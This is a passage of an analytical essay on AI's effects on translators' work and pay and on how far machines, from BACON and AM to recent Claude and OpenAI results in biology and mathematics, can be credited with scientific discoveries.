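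### What translators report

Surveys of translators are gloomier than the official counts. Realtid reported in 2026 that 36% of Swedish translators found it harder to get work because of AI, and that 46% felt pressure on their pay. The figures come from *Språkbransch i förändring*, a survey the trade union DIK ran in April and May 2024. Only 247 people answered, about 90 of whom translated, and the 46% applies only to self-employed translators, perhaps 70 people. DIK itself advises some caution.

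In a 2024 survey by Britain's Society of Authors, 36% of translators said they had already lost work to generative AI, and 43% said it had reduced their income. Slator's *GenAI in Literary Translation* notes that 78 of the 787 replies came from translators, so the 36% is about 28 people. A Hong Kong report, HK01's *翻譯員遭AI搶飯碗收入暴跌70% 業者揭潤飾文稿真相*, gives the same figure as more than a third of translators left unemployed, but the translators had reported losing work, not necessarily their jobs.

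The most recent surveys are larger but have similar problems. CEATL, a European federation of literary translators' associations, received 1,785 replies in January 2026. *Face à l'IA, 37 % des traducteurs littéraires interrogés envisageraient de changer* (Solym, 2026) reports that 37% had thought about leaving the profession in the past three years and about 30% had suffered financially from AI. Respondents volunteered, and nearly half said literary translation was not their main source of income. In *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI* (Bowker and Rodrigues, 2026), 29% of those who answered the question were thinking of leaving because of AI and 53% were not, but only 175 of the Quebec association's roughly 2,750 members completed the survey. *Work Prospects for Linguists* (Hebblethwaite, 2026) reports that British linguists were similarly divided about their own prospects for 2026. Pessimism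 was the most common answer, at 42%, though most were neutral or optimistic.

None of these surveys used a representative sample of translators. Those who have recently lost a client have more reason to answer a questionnaire about AI, which would make the losses look larger than they are. But those who have given up and left the association don't receive the questionnaire, which would make the losses look smaller. The answers are good evidence of how work is changing for those who replied, but they don't reliably show how many translators have lost work.

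### More words and less pay for each

Many translators who keep their work now spend more time post-editing. In the Chinese industry report that Peng cited, nearly 30% of jobs went to clients straight from the machine and about 40% were post-edited. Most of the Quebec translators who answered the question also agreed that their work had shifted towards post-editing.

The total volume of translation can grow while the amount of work for translators shrinks:

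hours of human work = total words × share that people handle ÷ words a person handles per hour

Suppose a company has people translate 900,000 words a year at 300 words an hour, which takes 3,000 hours. Machine translation then makes it worth translating manuals and customer reviews that the company used to leave in English, so the total rises to 3 million words. People post-edit 40% of it, or 1.2 million words, and nobody checks the rest. At 500 words an hour, the post-editing takes 2,400 hours. The company translates more than three times as much, and people handle a third more words, but they work 20% fewer hours.

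Translators are paid less per word for correcting machine output because each word takes less time. A translator who translates 300 words an hour at 10 cents a word earns $30 an hour. If the same translator can correct 500 words an hour, 6 cents a word would keep pay the same. If the company offers 5 cents, the translator earns $25 an hour, or less if the text is harder to correct than the company assumed. Clients are in a strong position to set the price because they can threaten to use the machine output uncorrected.

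These numbers are invented, but translators describe much the same thing. 虎嗅网's *年轻译员的窄路* (2026), which follows four Chinese translators, gives prices of 350 to 500 yuan per 1,000 characters for high-end work in 2017, and 150 to 200 yuan or less for most work now. Comparing high-end work with ordinary work exaggerates the fall. AI is also only part of the cause, because the pandemic had already hurt the trade and foreign companies were scaling back in China just as AI translation spread. But agencies there have repeatedly cut rates since 2024, and some now refuse to pay for repeated words.

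Post-editing may not be faster. In *翻訳業 2025O社*, 郭 was told at a Japanese translation company that tools which reuse old translations had cut the effort to about 70% of its former level, while post-editing a complex document could double it. The editor has to understand the original, as any translator does, and then compare the machine's version with it. Such work tends to go to inexperienced people who will accept the rate, though they are probably the least able to catch a mistake that reads fluently. About a third of the CEATL respondents had been offered post-editing work, and two thirds of those had turned it down.

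*AI and jobs* also describes a study of freelancers in which translators earned less because there were fewer jobs, while prices changed little. Some of the work has moved rather than disappeared. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025) finds that jobs on the technology side of the language industry look fairly healthy, although subtitlers are reportedly leaving over poorly paid post-editing.

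### Replacement, or a smaller profession

One view is that machines will replace translators almost entirely. Machines already match ordinary commercial translators in some major languages, which is good enough for many clients, and they cost almost nothing and are still improving. Demanding work isn't always safe either. HK01 reports that Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund, said the fund had cut its translators and interpreters from 200 to 50. They handled financial and diplomatic documents, the sort of work that defenders of the profession expect to stay with humans. Readers may also accept machine translation. Solym cites a German telephone survey in which 79% approved of using AI to translate books.

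The other view is that a smaller group will survive because someone has to answer for the translation. A hospital that gives patients a leaflet with the wrong dose wants to know who checked it. Human checking is useful if mistakes are serious and a second, independent check catches some of them, even if people are no more accurate than machines on average. Several of the 19 professional translators interviewed for *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (2026) worried that the software was reducing this checking. Peng made a similar argument about books, and claimed that no proper publisher prints a machine's draft as it stands. Such work can pay well. One of the Chinese translators runs a company that now specialises in medicine, and gets up to 8,000 yuan for a day of high-end interpreting, compared with 3,500 in 2017.

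The argument from responsibility is better than the more common argument that machines will never handle nuance, which has often proved wrong. But a software company could take responsibility instead of a translator, by guaranteeing its translations and buying insurance against errors, as manufacturers do for other products. Clients would probably accept this once insurers had enough claims data to set a price, though courts might take longer.

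For the next several years the smaller profession seems more likely, since machines have already taken over much of the translation of manuals, product listings and other ordinary text. Over thirty years it may have trouble finding recruits, because machines now do the cheap, simple jobs on which translators used to learn. The Chinese translators say that clients hire only people with experience, which beginners can't get. Of the 48 translators surveyed in Quebec who were in a position to supervise students, 23 were less willing than before or no longer willing. If too few beginners replace the experts who retire, some hospitals and courts may use unchecked machine translations because they can't find a qualified person to check them.

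## What counts as a discovery made by a machine

Horvitz forecast that robotic scientists would form theories and try to confirm them, and that people would credit automated scientists with world-changing breakthroughs. Checking this forecast requires deciding what a discovery is and when a machine has made one. Arguments about machine discovery often confuse these two questions. Critics may object that a result is trivial, which disputes that it is a discovery, or that people did the real work, which disputes that the machine made it.

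A discovery here means a result that is new, correct and worth having. If a computer multiplies two random 40-digit numbers, the answer is correct and almost certainly new, but it isn't worth having. Worth is the vaguest of the three conditions. *Computational Discovery in Pure Mathematics* (Colton, 2007) explains what it means in mathematics. Anyone can define a new kind of number, but mathematicians are unlikely to call it a discovery unless it has interesting properties or helps explain earlier results. A conjecture can be important because many other results would follow from it, or because it connects areas that seemed unrelated. Colton also counts shorter proofs and the correction of old mistakes. Heawood, for example, found a flaw in a proof that mathematicians had accepted for 11 years.

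How far a discovery is the machine's own depends on four questions:

- Who chose the problem?
- Who produced the idea?
- Who saw that it mattered?
- Who confirmed it?

To be credited with a discovery, a machine must at least have produced the idea. The other answers show how much more of the work it did. Requiring all four would be unfair, because human scientists often don't meet that standard. Many doctoral students get their problem from a supervisor, and astronomers, not Einstein, measured how far the sun bends starlight.

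### Calculation, search and rediscovery

Colton gives a simple example of calculation, in which a program did the arithmetic and algebra but he had the idea. The puzzle asks for a proof that n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3) is never a square number when n is a positive whole number. The program worked out the first four values, 24, 120, 360 and 840, and Colton noticed that each is one less than a square (25, 121, 361 and 841). If this always holds, the puzzle is solved, because two positive squares never differ by one. Colton then guessed that the expression equals (n² + 3n + 1)² − 1, and the program confirmed it.

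In 1961 a mathematician named Hurwitz used an IBM computer to look for large prime numbers, and in one session it found two that were bigger than any known before. The computer found the smaller one first, but because of the way it presented its output, Hurwitz read the larger one first. Colton reports that people still disagree about whether the smaller one was ever the largest known prime. The dispute is about whether a result counts as known when it is stored in a machine and no person has read it. The computer could not recognize that either number mattered, so the sensible answer is that the smaller prime never held the record.

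In a search, people describe the candidates and the test, and the machine finds which candidates pass. Researchers at Argonne, an American national laboratory, generated long lists of formulas and used a program called Otter to find single formulas that could replace all the usual axioms of group theory, a branch of algebra. The results were new, correct and interesting to specialists. But people had decided what form the candidates took and what they had to do. A machine contributes more of the idea when nobody has told it what to look for.

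A rediscovery does not meet the condition that a discovery be new. It can still be a useful test, since a program that finds a known law without help might find an unknown one by the same method. But the designers already know the law and can adjust the program until it finds it.

### BACON and Kepler's third law

BACON, a series of programs that Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and others developed from the late 1970s, is the best-known case of rediscovery. It looked for laws in tables of numbers. *Data-Driven Approaches to Empirical Discovery* (Langley and Zytkow, 1988) describes how it worked. If two quantities rose together, BACON calculated their ratio. If one rose while the other fell, it calculated their product. It treated each result as a new quantity and applied the same rules again until it found a quantity that stayed constant.

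Kepler's third law relates a planet's distance from the sun, D, to its period, P, which is the time it takes to orbit the sun. The table below uses the real values for three planets from *Rediscovering Kepler's Third Law* (Wolfram, 2019), with distances in units of the Earth's distance from the sun and periods in years.

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.607 | 0.622 | 1.000 |
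| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 | 1.176 | 0.850 | 1.000 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.810 | 1.234 | 1.000 |

BACON's rules lead to the law in three steps:

1. P rises with D, so the program calculates D/P. This is not constant, but it falls steadily.
2. D rises as D/P falls, so the program multiplies them and gets D²/P, which rises.
3. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so the program multiplies those two and gets D³/P², which is the same for all three planets to within one part in 10,000.

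The law is therefore that D³/P² is constant, or that the period grows as the 3/2 power of the distance. Kepler took years to find this, but BACON's designers had given the program most of what it needed. They had chosen distance and period, left out the planets' other properties, such as size and brightness, and supplied accurate numbers. They had also told the program that ratios and products were worth trying and that a constant counted as a law. Bradshaw, Langley and Simon (1983), in *Studying Scientific Discovery by Computer Simulation*, add that they had debugged the first versions mainly on data for Kepler's law and two others. BACON's success with Kepler's law therefore partly showed that the debugging had worked.

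Bradshaw and colleagues' main example is better evidence. Around 1760 the chemist Joseph Black worked out how to predict the final temperature of a mixture of two different liquids. He used measurements that were 25 to 35 years old and that other scientists had failed to make sense of. Black solved the problem by giving each substance its own number, now called its specific heat. BACON's designers had not built it with this law in mind, but it found both the law and the specific heats from similar data. Bradshaw and colleagues acknowledged that people had still chosen which quantities to measure, and that discovery also involves gathering data, inventing instruments and forming theories that explain the results.

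They had less support for calling Kepler's law a product of "pure Baconian induction", meaning that he got it from the data alone. Madden writes in *The Origins of Kepler's Third Law* that theory as well as observation influenced Kepler's earliest attempts. BACON therefore probably recovered Kepler's formula by a different method from the one he used.

### AM and Goldbach's conjecture

Douglas Lenat's program AM, which appeared in 1976, had a much less definite task, with no table of data or particular problem to work on. It started with about 100 basic concepts, such as sets, lists and equality, and had rules for forming new concepts and judging which were interesting.

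Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, reconstructs how AM reached its most famous results. When some examples of one concept were also examples of another, one of AM's rules defined a new concept for the overlap. AM used this rule to isolate factorisations with exactly two factors, which led it to the prime numbers. Another rule led it to try addition on primes only. It found that the sums covered the even numbers and conjectured that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, as 10 is 3 + 7 and 28 is 5 + 23. Christian Goldbach had made the same conjecture in 1742. BBC Science Focus' *Can computers make discoveries?* reports that this is widely believed to be the first discovery, or rediscovery, by a computer "without overt human intervention".

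Haase's account casts some doubt on that phrase. AM began without numbers and had to get to them from lists. Lenat had supplied a definition of list equality that essentially compares the first items of two lists, then their second items, and so on. AM itself dropped the comparison of items and kept the rest, which left a definition that only checks whether the lists are the same length. A rule called CANONIZE then replaced every item with the letter T, so that all lists of three items became T, T, T. Lenat recognised these rows of Ts as whole numbers and named the concept "Numbers". Haase points out that Lenat, not the program, made the connection. CANONIZE also only ever worked this one time, on the step that mattered most.

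In the best-known criticism, *AM* (1984), Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna used the program AM as an example of AI researchers' bad habit of building large, impressive programs without stating clearly what made them work. They called AM's techniques "somewhat obscure". Readers who don't know which rules produced a result cannot tell how much of it the program's author put in.

Lenat and John Seely Brown replied in the same issue of the journal with *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*. They traced much of AM's success to its representation of concepts as short programs in the language Lisp. A small change to a mathematical definition written in Lisp often yields another meaningful definition, as it did with the lists. This is a good explanation, but it concedes a lot, because it means that the people who designed Lisp, and Lenat in choosing it, had made the interesting concepts easy to reach.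 Lenat and Brown also accepted that AM ran out of ideas because it could not invent new rules for the new subjects it reached, and they asked "where the meaning really resides" in concepts that a program finds.

The computer scientist Tom Dietterich thought that AM's behavior was novel and interesting but its method was a failure, because nobody ran the follow-up experiments that would have explained its successes. This seems right. AM came closer than BACON to making its own discovery, since no one had directed it to look for primes. But its best results were already known, and it could not prove them. Lenat had also both written the rules for what was interesting and read the output. Later programs share this last problem. Colton, Bundy and Walsh, in *On The Notion Of Interestingness In Automated Mathematical Discovery*, compared how five of them estimate which concepts and conjectures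 are interesting. When designers write such a measure, they have already decided part of what matters.

### Proposing a theorem and proving it

In 1958 Simon and his colleague Allen Newell predicted that "within ten years a digital computer will discover and prove an important mathematical theorem." Colton examined whether this had happened and concluded that by 2002 computers had discovered theorems and proved theorems, but had never done both for a theorem that mathematicians considered important.

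In 1996, a program called EQP ran for about eight days and proved Herbert Robbins's conjecture that a certain kind of algebra is always of a familiar type, which mathematicians had been trying to settle for over 60 years. But Robbins had proposed the conjecture, and a researcher named Winker had used a mix of programs and ordinary mathematics to find a simpler statement that would imply it. Graffiti, a program by Siemion Fajtlowicz, proposed conjectures of its own. It looked for relationships between numerical properties of graphs, which are networks of points and lines, and discarded those that were trivial or that failed on its stored examples. Fajtlowicz sent the remaining conjectures he could not easily prove to other mathematicians, who proved some, refuted others, and wrote more than 60 papers about them.

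Most other mathematical software only "facilitates" discovery, in Colton's word, because the user usually has at least a rough idea of the result before using the computer. He thought the prediction failed mainly because Newell and Simon assumed the machine would work by itself.

Colton's test is stricter than the one people apply to each other. Goldbach is famous for a conjecture he did not prove, and Andrew Wiles for proving a theorem that Fermat had stated about 350 years earlier. By the same standard, EQP discovered a proof, though not the theorem, and Graffiti discovered some good conjectures. Naming exactly what the machine found will matter for the proofs that AI systems produced in 2026, since people had posed most of those problems long before.

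### The pattern in viral DNA

The four questions are harder to answer for a result that Anthropic announced on 23 September 2026. The company wrote in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude had "autonomously discovered" the system, "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

The search was for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, the reverse of the usual direction. Biologists use them as tools and hoped to find unusual ones among the vast number of genetic sequences that nobody has examined. Scripps News reports that the company's biologists told Claude to look for "interesting new examples". *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Irish Times, reports that they also gave it five known reverse transcriptases to start from,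 and that they did not publish the exact prompts.

About 950 agent sessions then ran for roughly 21 hours. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Anthropic's own technical report by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes a survey of 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins. According to PJ Media's *An AI Went Looking Through DNA and Found Something Humans Had Missed* (2026), the agents collected more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, picked out about 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed these to 20.

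*Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) describes how an AI agent noticed a repeating sequence in the raw DNA next to the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. The enzyme came from a jumbo phage, an unusually large virus that infects bacteria. The agent counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them, searched the literature for earlier descriptions of the pattern, and filed a report for people to read. The repeated units are about 200 DNA letters long, and a second gene of unknown function sits nearby. Anthropic named the arrangement ART, for "array-associated reverse transcriptase". It resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing, which biologists also first noticed as a strange series of repeats.

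People prepared the samples, ran the laboratory experiments and interpreted the results, as Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* reports. The experiments showed that the repeats produce a set of separate short RNAs, which suggests that the virus uses them for something, though nobody knows what. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on X about a molecular machine that the company suspected "could represent a new gene editing mechanism". By late October Anthropic was describing it more cautiously as an enzyme system "whose function is still unknown".

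### Mestre's claim

Within days Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same systems for four years. He had come across the enzymes in 2022, and in 2023 a company he advised filed a patent application that covered them and named him as a co-inventor. His group called them "jumbotrons". He said they had known about the repeats for more than a year and had identified the RNAs from the same public data Anthropic used, which came from a 2022 experiment on infected bacteria. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, told the New York Times that he and others had been discussing these systems with Mestre for years.

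Mestre had not published this work, but he had shown it to Claude. Over three years he had used the model to write code and revise drafts, including those of his dissertation and a paper on jumbotrons. At first he suspected that Anthropic had trained later models on these conversations. He later told CNN, in an article that Scripps News carried, that he could not prove this. He said he thought it more plausible that people had guided the search more than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests.

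Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work describing the system. It said that it had not trained Claude on any users' transcripts and that its biologists could not see those transcripts. It said Claude's main contribution was connecting the enzyme with the repeats and the neighbouring protein.

These statements could all be true. Mestre says he had the result first, and Anthropic says nobody had published it. Two groups that search the same databases for odd reverse transcriptases could easily find the same one, as Mestre acknowledged. Anthropic could do more to settle the matter by publishing its prompts and full session logs, which would also show how much its scientists steered the search.

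People chose to look for reverse transcriptases and supplied the examples, but the agents decided which of thousands of candidates to study closely. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, says that four of the report's six authors are senior molecular biologists, and that such experts know where to look.

The idea was that the enzyme, the repeats and the second gene belong together. Biologists already knew the enzyme, and a 2021 paper had described a stretch of noncoding DNA beside it. If Anthropic's account is accurate, an agent produced the rest. It did more than search through candidates that people had listed, since no one had told the agents to look for repeats. Yoon and colleagues explain that ordinary software for such surveys sorts sequences by features chosen in advance and so overlooks anything unexpected.

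The agent also judged the pattern important enough to investigate and report. Gustavo Sudre, who works on AI and brain imaging at King's College London, called this use of judgement "a real shift" from asking a program to analyse a given dataset. Whether the judgement was right depends on what the system does. People still have to find that out, which Sudre also said is most of the work.

Confirmation is incomplete for the same reason. Anyone can check that the repeats exist, and the RNA experiments support the view that they do something, but no one has confirmed a function or a use.

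Claude probably made a real observation, which was new to the published literature but not to Mestre's group. It is a small discovery if "new" means unpublished, but a rediscovery if "new" means previously unknown to anyone. Calling it the autonomous discovery of an enzyme system overstates both how much was new and how much the agents did alone.

### Whether a machine is only an instrument

A more general objection, which would apply even if Mestre had never looked at a phage, is that AI systems are tools, and tools don't get credit for discoveries. Galileo discovered moons of Jupiter with a telescope, but we credit him rather than the telescope. MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* observes that AI companies present their systems as discoverers rather than as tools like microscopes. Critics think this misdescribes science, in which new knowledge comes from many people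 working together with a growing stock of tools. On this view, credit for ART belongs to the biologists who used Claude, the engineers who built it and the scientists who filled the databases.

The comparison with a telescope fails in one respect. Galileo noticed the moons himself once the telescope showed them to him, but in Anthropic's account the agent noticed the pattern and people learned of it from the agent's report. A closer comparison is with a doctoral student whose supervisor chooses the topic, pays for the equipment and later confirms the result. The student still gets credit for spotting what others had missed. It matters little that Claude learned its biology from other people's work, since students do too. But if Claude had learned this particular result from Mestre, it would have repeated a finding rather than made one.

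A defender of the objection can answer that credit brings responsibility as well as recording who did what. Scientists who get credit for a result defend it, and if it is wrong they withdraw it and lose some of their reputation. A program does none of this, so people have to answer for what it produces. I think this is a good reason to keep machines off the list of authors, but it doesn't change who produced the idea. One can hold Anthropic's biologists responsible for the ART report and still believe that an agent found the repeats.

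Researchers and journals have never been consistent about crediting programs as authors. Colton recounts that Newell, Simon and their colleague Cliff Shaw submitted a paper with their program, the Logic Theory Machine, as a co-author after it found a more elegant proof of a theorem in Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. The journal refused the paper because it listed a program as a co-author. The mathematician Doron Zeilberger, however, regularly publishes with his computer, which he calls Shalosh B. Ekhad.

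Horvitz's forecast depends partly on who gets credit, because it uses the word "attributed". If everyone came to regard AI as an instrument, the forecast could fail even if machines were producing most of the ideas. It could also come true too easily if the press repeated whatever companies announced. ART was credited to a machine on the day it was announced, and within the week a person had a rival claim to it. A fair reading of "attributed" would require informed scientists with no stake in the matter to credit the machine after seeing the records of who did what.

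### A Nobel Prize as the test

The Japanese systems biologist Hiroaki Kitano has proposed a more demanding target, the Nobel Turing Challenge, which is to build an AI system by 2050 that can autonomously make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. "Turing" refers to Alan Turing's test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by their answers alone. In Kitano's version, the system's work should be hard to distinguish from that of the best human scientists.

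The challenge has the same date as Horvitz's "mid-century" forecast but is easier to judge. Nobel committees have a long record of deciding which discoveries are important, and they don't sell AI. There is no such record for deciding what is "world-changing", the standard Horvitz uses. The challenge also requires the machine to work autonomously, while Horvitz's forecast only requires the discovery to be attributed to AI.

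Whether a discovery is worthy of a Nobel Prize has some practical problems as a test. Prizes often come decades after the work, so a discovery made in 2045 might not be recognized until 2070. The science prizes go only to people, so a committee could reward a machine's discovery only by naming its builders or users. Judges of the forecast would have to decide what counts as "worthy" without an actual award. There is also no Nobel Prize in mathematics, so the test would exclude a proof of even the most famous conjecture.

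The comparison with human scientists tests the quality of the work but not who did it. A brilliant paper looks the same whether a machine worked alone or a team of experts chose its problem, discarded its bad ideas and rewrote its conclusions. Two groups of judges could solve this. One would assess the discovery without knowing where it came from, and the other would read the complete logs, including the failed runs, to see which decisions people had made. "Autonomously" would still need a definition. If the machine has to choose its own problem, ART would fail even if it proved as important as CRISPR. If people may set a broad goal, as supervisors do for students, a similar search could pass, provided the machine then worked out what the discovered system does and directed the experiments that confirmed it.

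## Machine discoveries in mathematics and computer science

The clearest cases of machines producing new ideas come from mathematics and theoretical computer science, where nobody has to run an experiment. A computer can check a proof in minutes if it is written in the right form, so a system can propose an argument, find the mistake and try again in less time than a biologist needs to grow one culture. OpenAI (2026) summarises a March 2026 conversation in which the mathematician Terence Tao and OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, discussed how AI could help mathematicians, especially where verification is strong. They also thought that frontier research still depended on human judgement and creativity, a view that became harder to maintain as the year went on.

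### The propose-and-check loop

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs. Its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by the rules of logic. Its creator, de Moura (2025), starts a set of introductory slides on the language with odd numbers. The short proof below also starts with them and shows that the sum of two odd numbers is even.

```
theorem odd_add_odd (m n : Nat)
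    (hm : ∃ a : Nat, m = 2 * a + 1)
    (hn : ∃ b : Nat, n = 2 * b + 1) :
    ∃ c : Nat, m + n = 2 * c := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b + 1, by omega⟩
```

1. The first line names the theorem and introduces two natural numbers, m and n.
2. The second is an assumption, labelled hm. It states that there is (∃) a number a for which m = 2a + 1, which is what it means for m to be odd.
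3. The third makes the same assumption about n, using b.
4. The fourth is the claim to be proved, that m + n is twice some number c. The word "by" marks the start of the proof.
5. The fifth takes the number a out of the first assumption and labels the equation m = 2a + 1 as ha.
6. The sixth does the same for b.
7. The last gives a + b + 1 as the value of c. Omega, a routine for whole-number arithmetic, then proves that m + n = 2(a + b + 1).

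Suppose a language model had written a + b in the last line and forgotten the 1. Lean would reject the proof, because 2a + 1 + 2b + 1 never equals 2(a + b), and would report the line where it failed. The model could then correct that line. Research problems need far more attempts, but the loop is much the same:

1. Someone states the problem, in Lean or in ordinary words.
2. The model proposes a proof, or a smaller result that would help.
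3. A checker tests the proposal. This may be Lean, a program that scores answers, or a second model that reads the argument and may miss errors.
4. The model uses the error message or score to repair the attempt, or gives up on it.
5. It builds on whatever has passed until it has a complete proof.

Most attempts at machine discovery fail. Anthropic describes how Jarred Sumner, the programmer behind the Bun rewrite, asked Claude to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis, though he is not a mathematician. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. When Sumner told it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself. It still did not prove the hypothesis, but it found a new lower bound related to it.

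Until recently, putting proofs into Lean was slow. In Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*, the mathematician Floris van Doorn says that a one-page textbook proof took days or even weeks, even with all the necessary definitions already in place. AI has removed much of that delay. According to ENTER.CO's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, OpenAI's model found a research-level proof one day in October 2026 and verified it in Lean the next.

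### From the four-colour theorem to AlphaEvolve

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries match. They reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries, which a computer spent more than 1,000 hours checking. The idea was theirs, so this was calculation by machine rather than discovery. Their proof started a long argument about whether mathematicians should accept a proof that nobody can check by hand. The program EQP, which settled the Robbins problem in 1996, made a larger contribution because it found the steps of the proof itself.

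In 2023, Google DeepMind's FunSearch used a language model to write short programs. Another program scored their results, and the best ones went back to the model as examples to improve on. FunSearch was applied to the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of points on a certain kind of grid with no three in a line. In eight dimensions, it found a set of 512 points, when the largest known had 496. Its successor AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, worked on longer programs. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 needs.

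Both systems needed a problem in which a better answer gets a higher score, and people had to write the scoring rule. A score can show that 512 points are possible, but showing that 513 are impossible takes a proof that covers every case. Most famous open problems require such a proof.

### Erdős's problems and hundreds of others

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, some central to their subjects and others that hardly anyone had tried to solve. Google DeepMind's AI solved nine of them in 2026. The number solved is weak evidence of the work's importance, since one good problem can matter more than nine obscure ones.

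In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Erdős made about 80 years ago. He proposed that, for n points on a plane, the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than n. The model proved that some arrangements produce more pairs than this allows. OpenAI says it was testing a general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős problems and had not aimed it at this one. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper to explain it. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who called the result "the unique interesting result produced autonomously by AI so far".

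Another result soon followed. In July, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used Claude to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when one set of polynomial formulas can undo another. OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* in August. Zvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, observes that other models could solve some of the same problems once people knew which ones to try, which would mean that choosing the problems was a larger part of the work than it appears.

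Then, on 6 October, OpenAI released results on 372 problems. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), the company said that almost all came from a single agent given a single prompt. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, give the number of problems the model tried as about 4,000. OpenAI claimed to have fully solved about 234 of the 372 (63%), or about 6% of those tried. Only 42% of the 372 came with a complete Lean proof, and within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

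Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. If failed attempts cost as much, each full solution cost between $1,700 and $17,000, less than a few months of a mathematician's salary. It is harder to say how little people contributed, because OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the proofs.

### Local smoothing

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that its model had proved the local smoothing conjecture in every dimension. Christopher Sogge had proposed the conjecture in 1991. It concerns waves, which can focus sharply at one place for an instant but cannot stay that sharp for long. Averaged over time, a wave should therefore be smoother than at its sharpest moment, and the conjecture states how much smoother.

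The conjecture mattered mainly for its consequences. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* lists two other central problems that the proof settles: Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture. The Kakeya conjecture concerns how small a region can be if it can hold a needle pointing in every direction. Mathematicians did not prove it in three dimensions until 2025.

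People posed the problem and spent 35 years on partial results before OpenAI's model produced the proof. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the company's manuscripts "a form of raw research data", which outside experts still have to turn into something other mathematicians can understand.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The second result that OpenAI announced that day concerned 3-SAT, the problem of meeting a list of conditions by making each of n variables true or false. Each condition offers three ways to meet it, as in

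(a or b or not c) and (not a or c or d)

Making a and c true meets both conditions. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ combinations, too many to try them all. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which states that for some fixed c greater than zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps, where n is the number of variables. Under this hypothesis, a faster algorithm might slow this growth, but adding some fixed number of variables would always double the work.

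The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow sets out the refutation in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a factor that matters much less, the new algorithm needs about 2^(n × f(n)) steps, where

f(n) = K × log log n ÷ √(log n)

and K is a constant. As n grows, f(n) falls towards zero. Whatever c is, f(n) eventually drops below it, so the hypothesis is false. But f(n) falls extremely slowly, as these values for K = 1 and logarithms to base 2 show:

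| Number of variables, n | f(n) |
|---|---|
| 2^16 | 1.00 |
| 2^100 | 0.66 |
| 2^10,000 | 0.13 |
| 2^1,000,000 | 0.02 |

Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination on any problem with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses (the conditions). The observable universe contains only about 2^266 atoms, so the algorithm will never speed up a real computation. Anthropic published its own refutation the same day. According to Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, Anthropic's algorithm is faster than trying every combination only on problems with more than 10^10,000 variables.

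The refutation matters because researchers had relied on ETH in hundreds of papers to argue that other problems are hard. Those problems may still be hard, as Fortnow points out, but the arguments no longer establish that they are. The algorithm also gives no new results for many other hard problems, such as planning the shortest tour of a set of cities. P versus NP, the most famous question in the field, remains open.

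Both companies date the discovery to 16 October. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, October 2026) states that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input. By 28 October, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary 18-page proof. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reproduces their statement that the main ideas behind the proof's constructions were their own, though they had used ChatGPT extensively to explore and write up the argument.

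The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions* reports that Ryan Williams, who had long doubted the hypothesis, felt vindicated. Impagliazzo would have preferred the discovery to come from a person who could explain how they had thought of it.

### Minimum spanning trees

An engineer may want to connect a set of towns by cable, knowing the price of every possible link. Computer scientists call the cheapest set of links that joins all the towns a minimum spanning tree. Good methods for finding one have existed for a century, but for decades nobody knew whether an algorithm that makes no random choices could always do so in linear time, meaning time proportional to the number of possible links.

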